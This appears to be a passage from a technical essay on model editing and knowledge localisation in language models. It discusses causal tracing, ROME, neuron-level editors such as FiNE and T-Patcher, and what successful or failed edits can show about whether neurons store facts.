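Niu and colleagues agree that tracing is unreliable, but reject the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help people change its behaviour. They blame the focus on feed-forward layers and argue for studying the whole circuit, including attention. Hase and colleagues think tracing was useful for choosing which token to edit at, because ROME works best at the last token of the subject. They also think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point. Jacques Thibodeau had warned in an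 earlier post, *But is it really in Rome?* (2022), that ROME is more finicky than it first appears and that readers could infer too much from its results.

Many researchers now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, uses the default layer set by a software package. This is consistent with the finding that one good layer works for nearly all facts.

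Hase and colleagues traced and edited whole layers, so their results provide little direct evidence about knowledge neurons. In a comparable experiment, researchers would edit many individual neurons for the same fact and check whether attribution scores predict editing success after accounting for how active each neuron is.

### Neuron-level editing in newer models

Some recent methods have returned to editing single neurons. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) introduced FiNE, which finds feed-forward neurons relevant to a fact and changes only their weights. FiNE was designed to address ROME's excessive focus on the subject, which causes errors when a question about the same subject concerns another relation. On GPT-J, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, FiNE outperformed editors based on causal tracing, with the largest gains in locality. This suggests that neuron-level editing can work in models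 the size of GPT-J, even though the original edits failed there. It doesn't vindicate the original method, because FiNE finds and changes neurons differently. The consistency-aware selection of Chen and colleagues also suggests that selecting neurons better can make edits less damaging.

Changing fewer weights can improve locality even if the fact isn't stored in them, because the edit has fewer chances to affect other prompts. Locality therefore has to be judged together with the edit's intended effect. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* compared methods for suppressing knowledge about images, and the one that best preserved other knowledge was also less effective at suppressing the target. The neurons it selected may have had little to do with any particular piece of knowledge.

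Other methods add neurons instead of changing existing ones. T-Patcher freezes the model and trains a new neuron in the last feed-forward layer for each mistake (up to five per fact in GPT-J). In Yao and colleagues' tests on CounterFact, GPT-J gave the new answer after every edit and for 84% of reworded prompts. But locality was only 8%, so the new neurons were also active on many prompts about similar subjects. Locality was 96% on ZsRE, where the questions used to test it are less closely related to the edited fact.

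*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) adds a single neuron and uses a diffusion model to generate its weights. After 1,024 CounterFact edits to Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), reliability was 99.9%. Generality was 62% or 66% and locality 79% or 86%, depending on how they were calculated. The approach also works on GPT-J and Llama-3.

### What an edit can prove

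The added neurons can change the model's answer, even though they did not exist when it learned the original fact and so cannot have stored it. A successful edit therefore shows that a neuron can control an answer, but not that it stored the original fact.

Editing an existing neuron can change a model's answer even if the neuron did not store the original fact. Suppose that, when asked for Ireland's capital, a model gives "Dublin" a logit of 8 and "Paris" a logit of 2, and that an active neuron contributes to neither. If a researcher rewrites the neuron's output vector so that it adds 10 to "Paris", then "Paris" leads by 4 and has a probability of 98% against "Dublin". Zeroing the same neuron before the edit would not have changed either logit.

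Erasing a fact is therefore a better test of storage than replacing it. Replacement overwrites part of the neuron's output vector, so it requires only that the neuron activate on the right prompts. Erasing alone tests whether the old output vector mattered. Dai and colleagues could have tested this for single facts by subtracting t without adding 8t′ and comparing the result with the same subtraction in equally active neurons. Even if the old vector did matter, the neuron might only relay the answer rather than store it.

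Locality is evidence about a different part of the neuron, its input side. If a new output vector changes the answer for Ireland but not the answer for France or the answer about Ireland's currency, the neuron must be much more active on the first question than on the other two. Its input side then distinguishes both the subject and the relation. Good locality on similar subjects and on other relations is therefore evidence of specificity, provided that the edit also works, but it doesn't show what the old output vector contained.

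Failed edits are just as hard to interpret. An edit may fail because the researcher chose the wrong neurons, used constants that don't suit the model, or left enough other neurons unedited to support the old answer. If that support is spread as widely as in Llama-7B, editing four neurons could fail to change a fact even if they hold part of it. A failure is more informative if the same kind of edit, with the same number of neurons and the same amount of tuning, succeeds elsewhere in the model.
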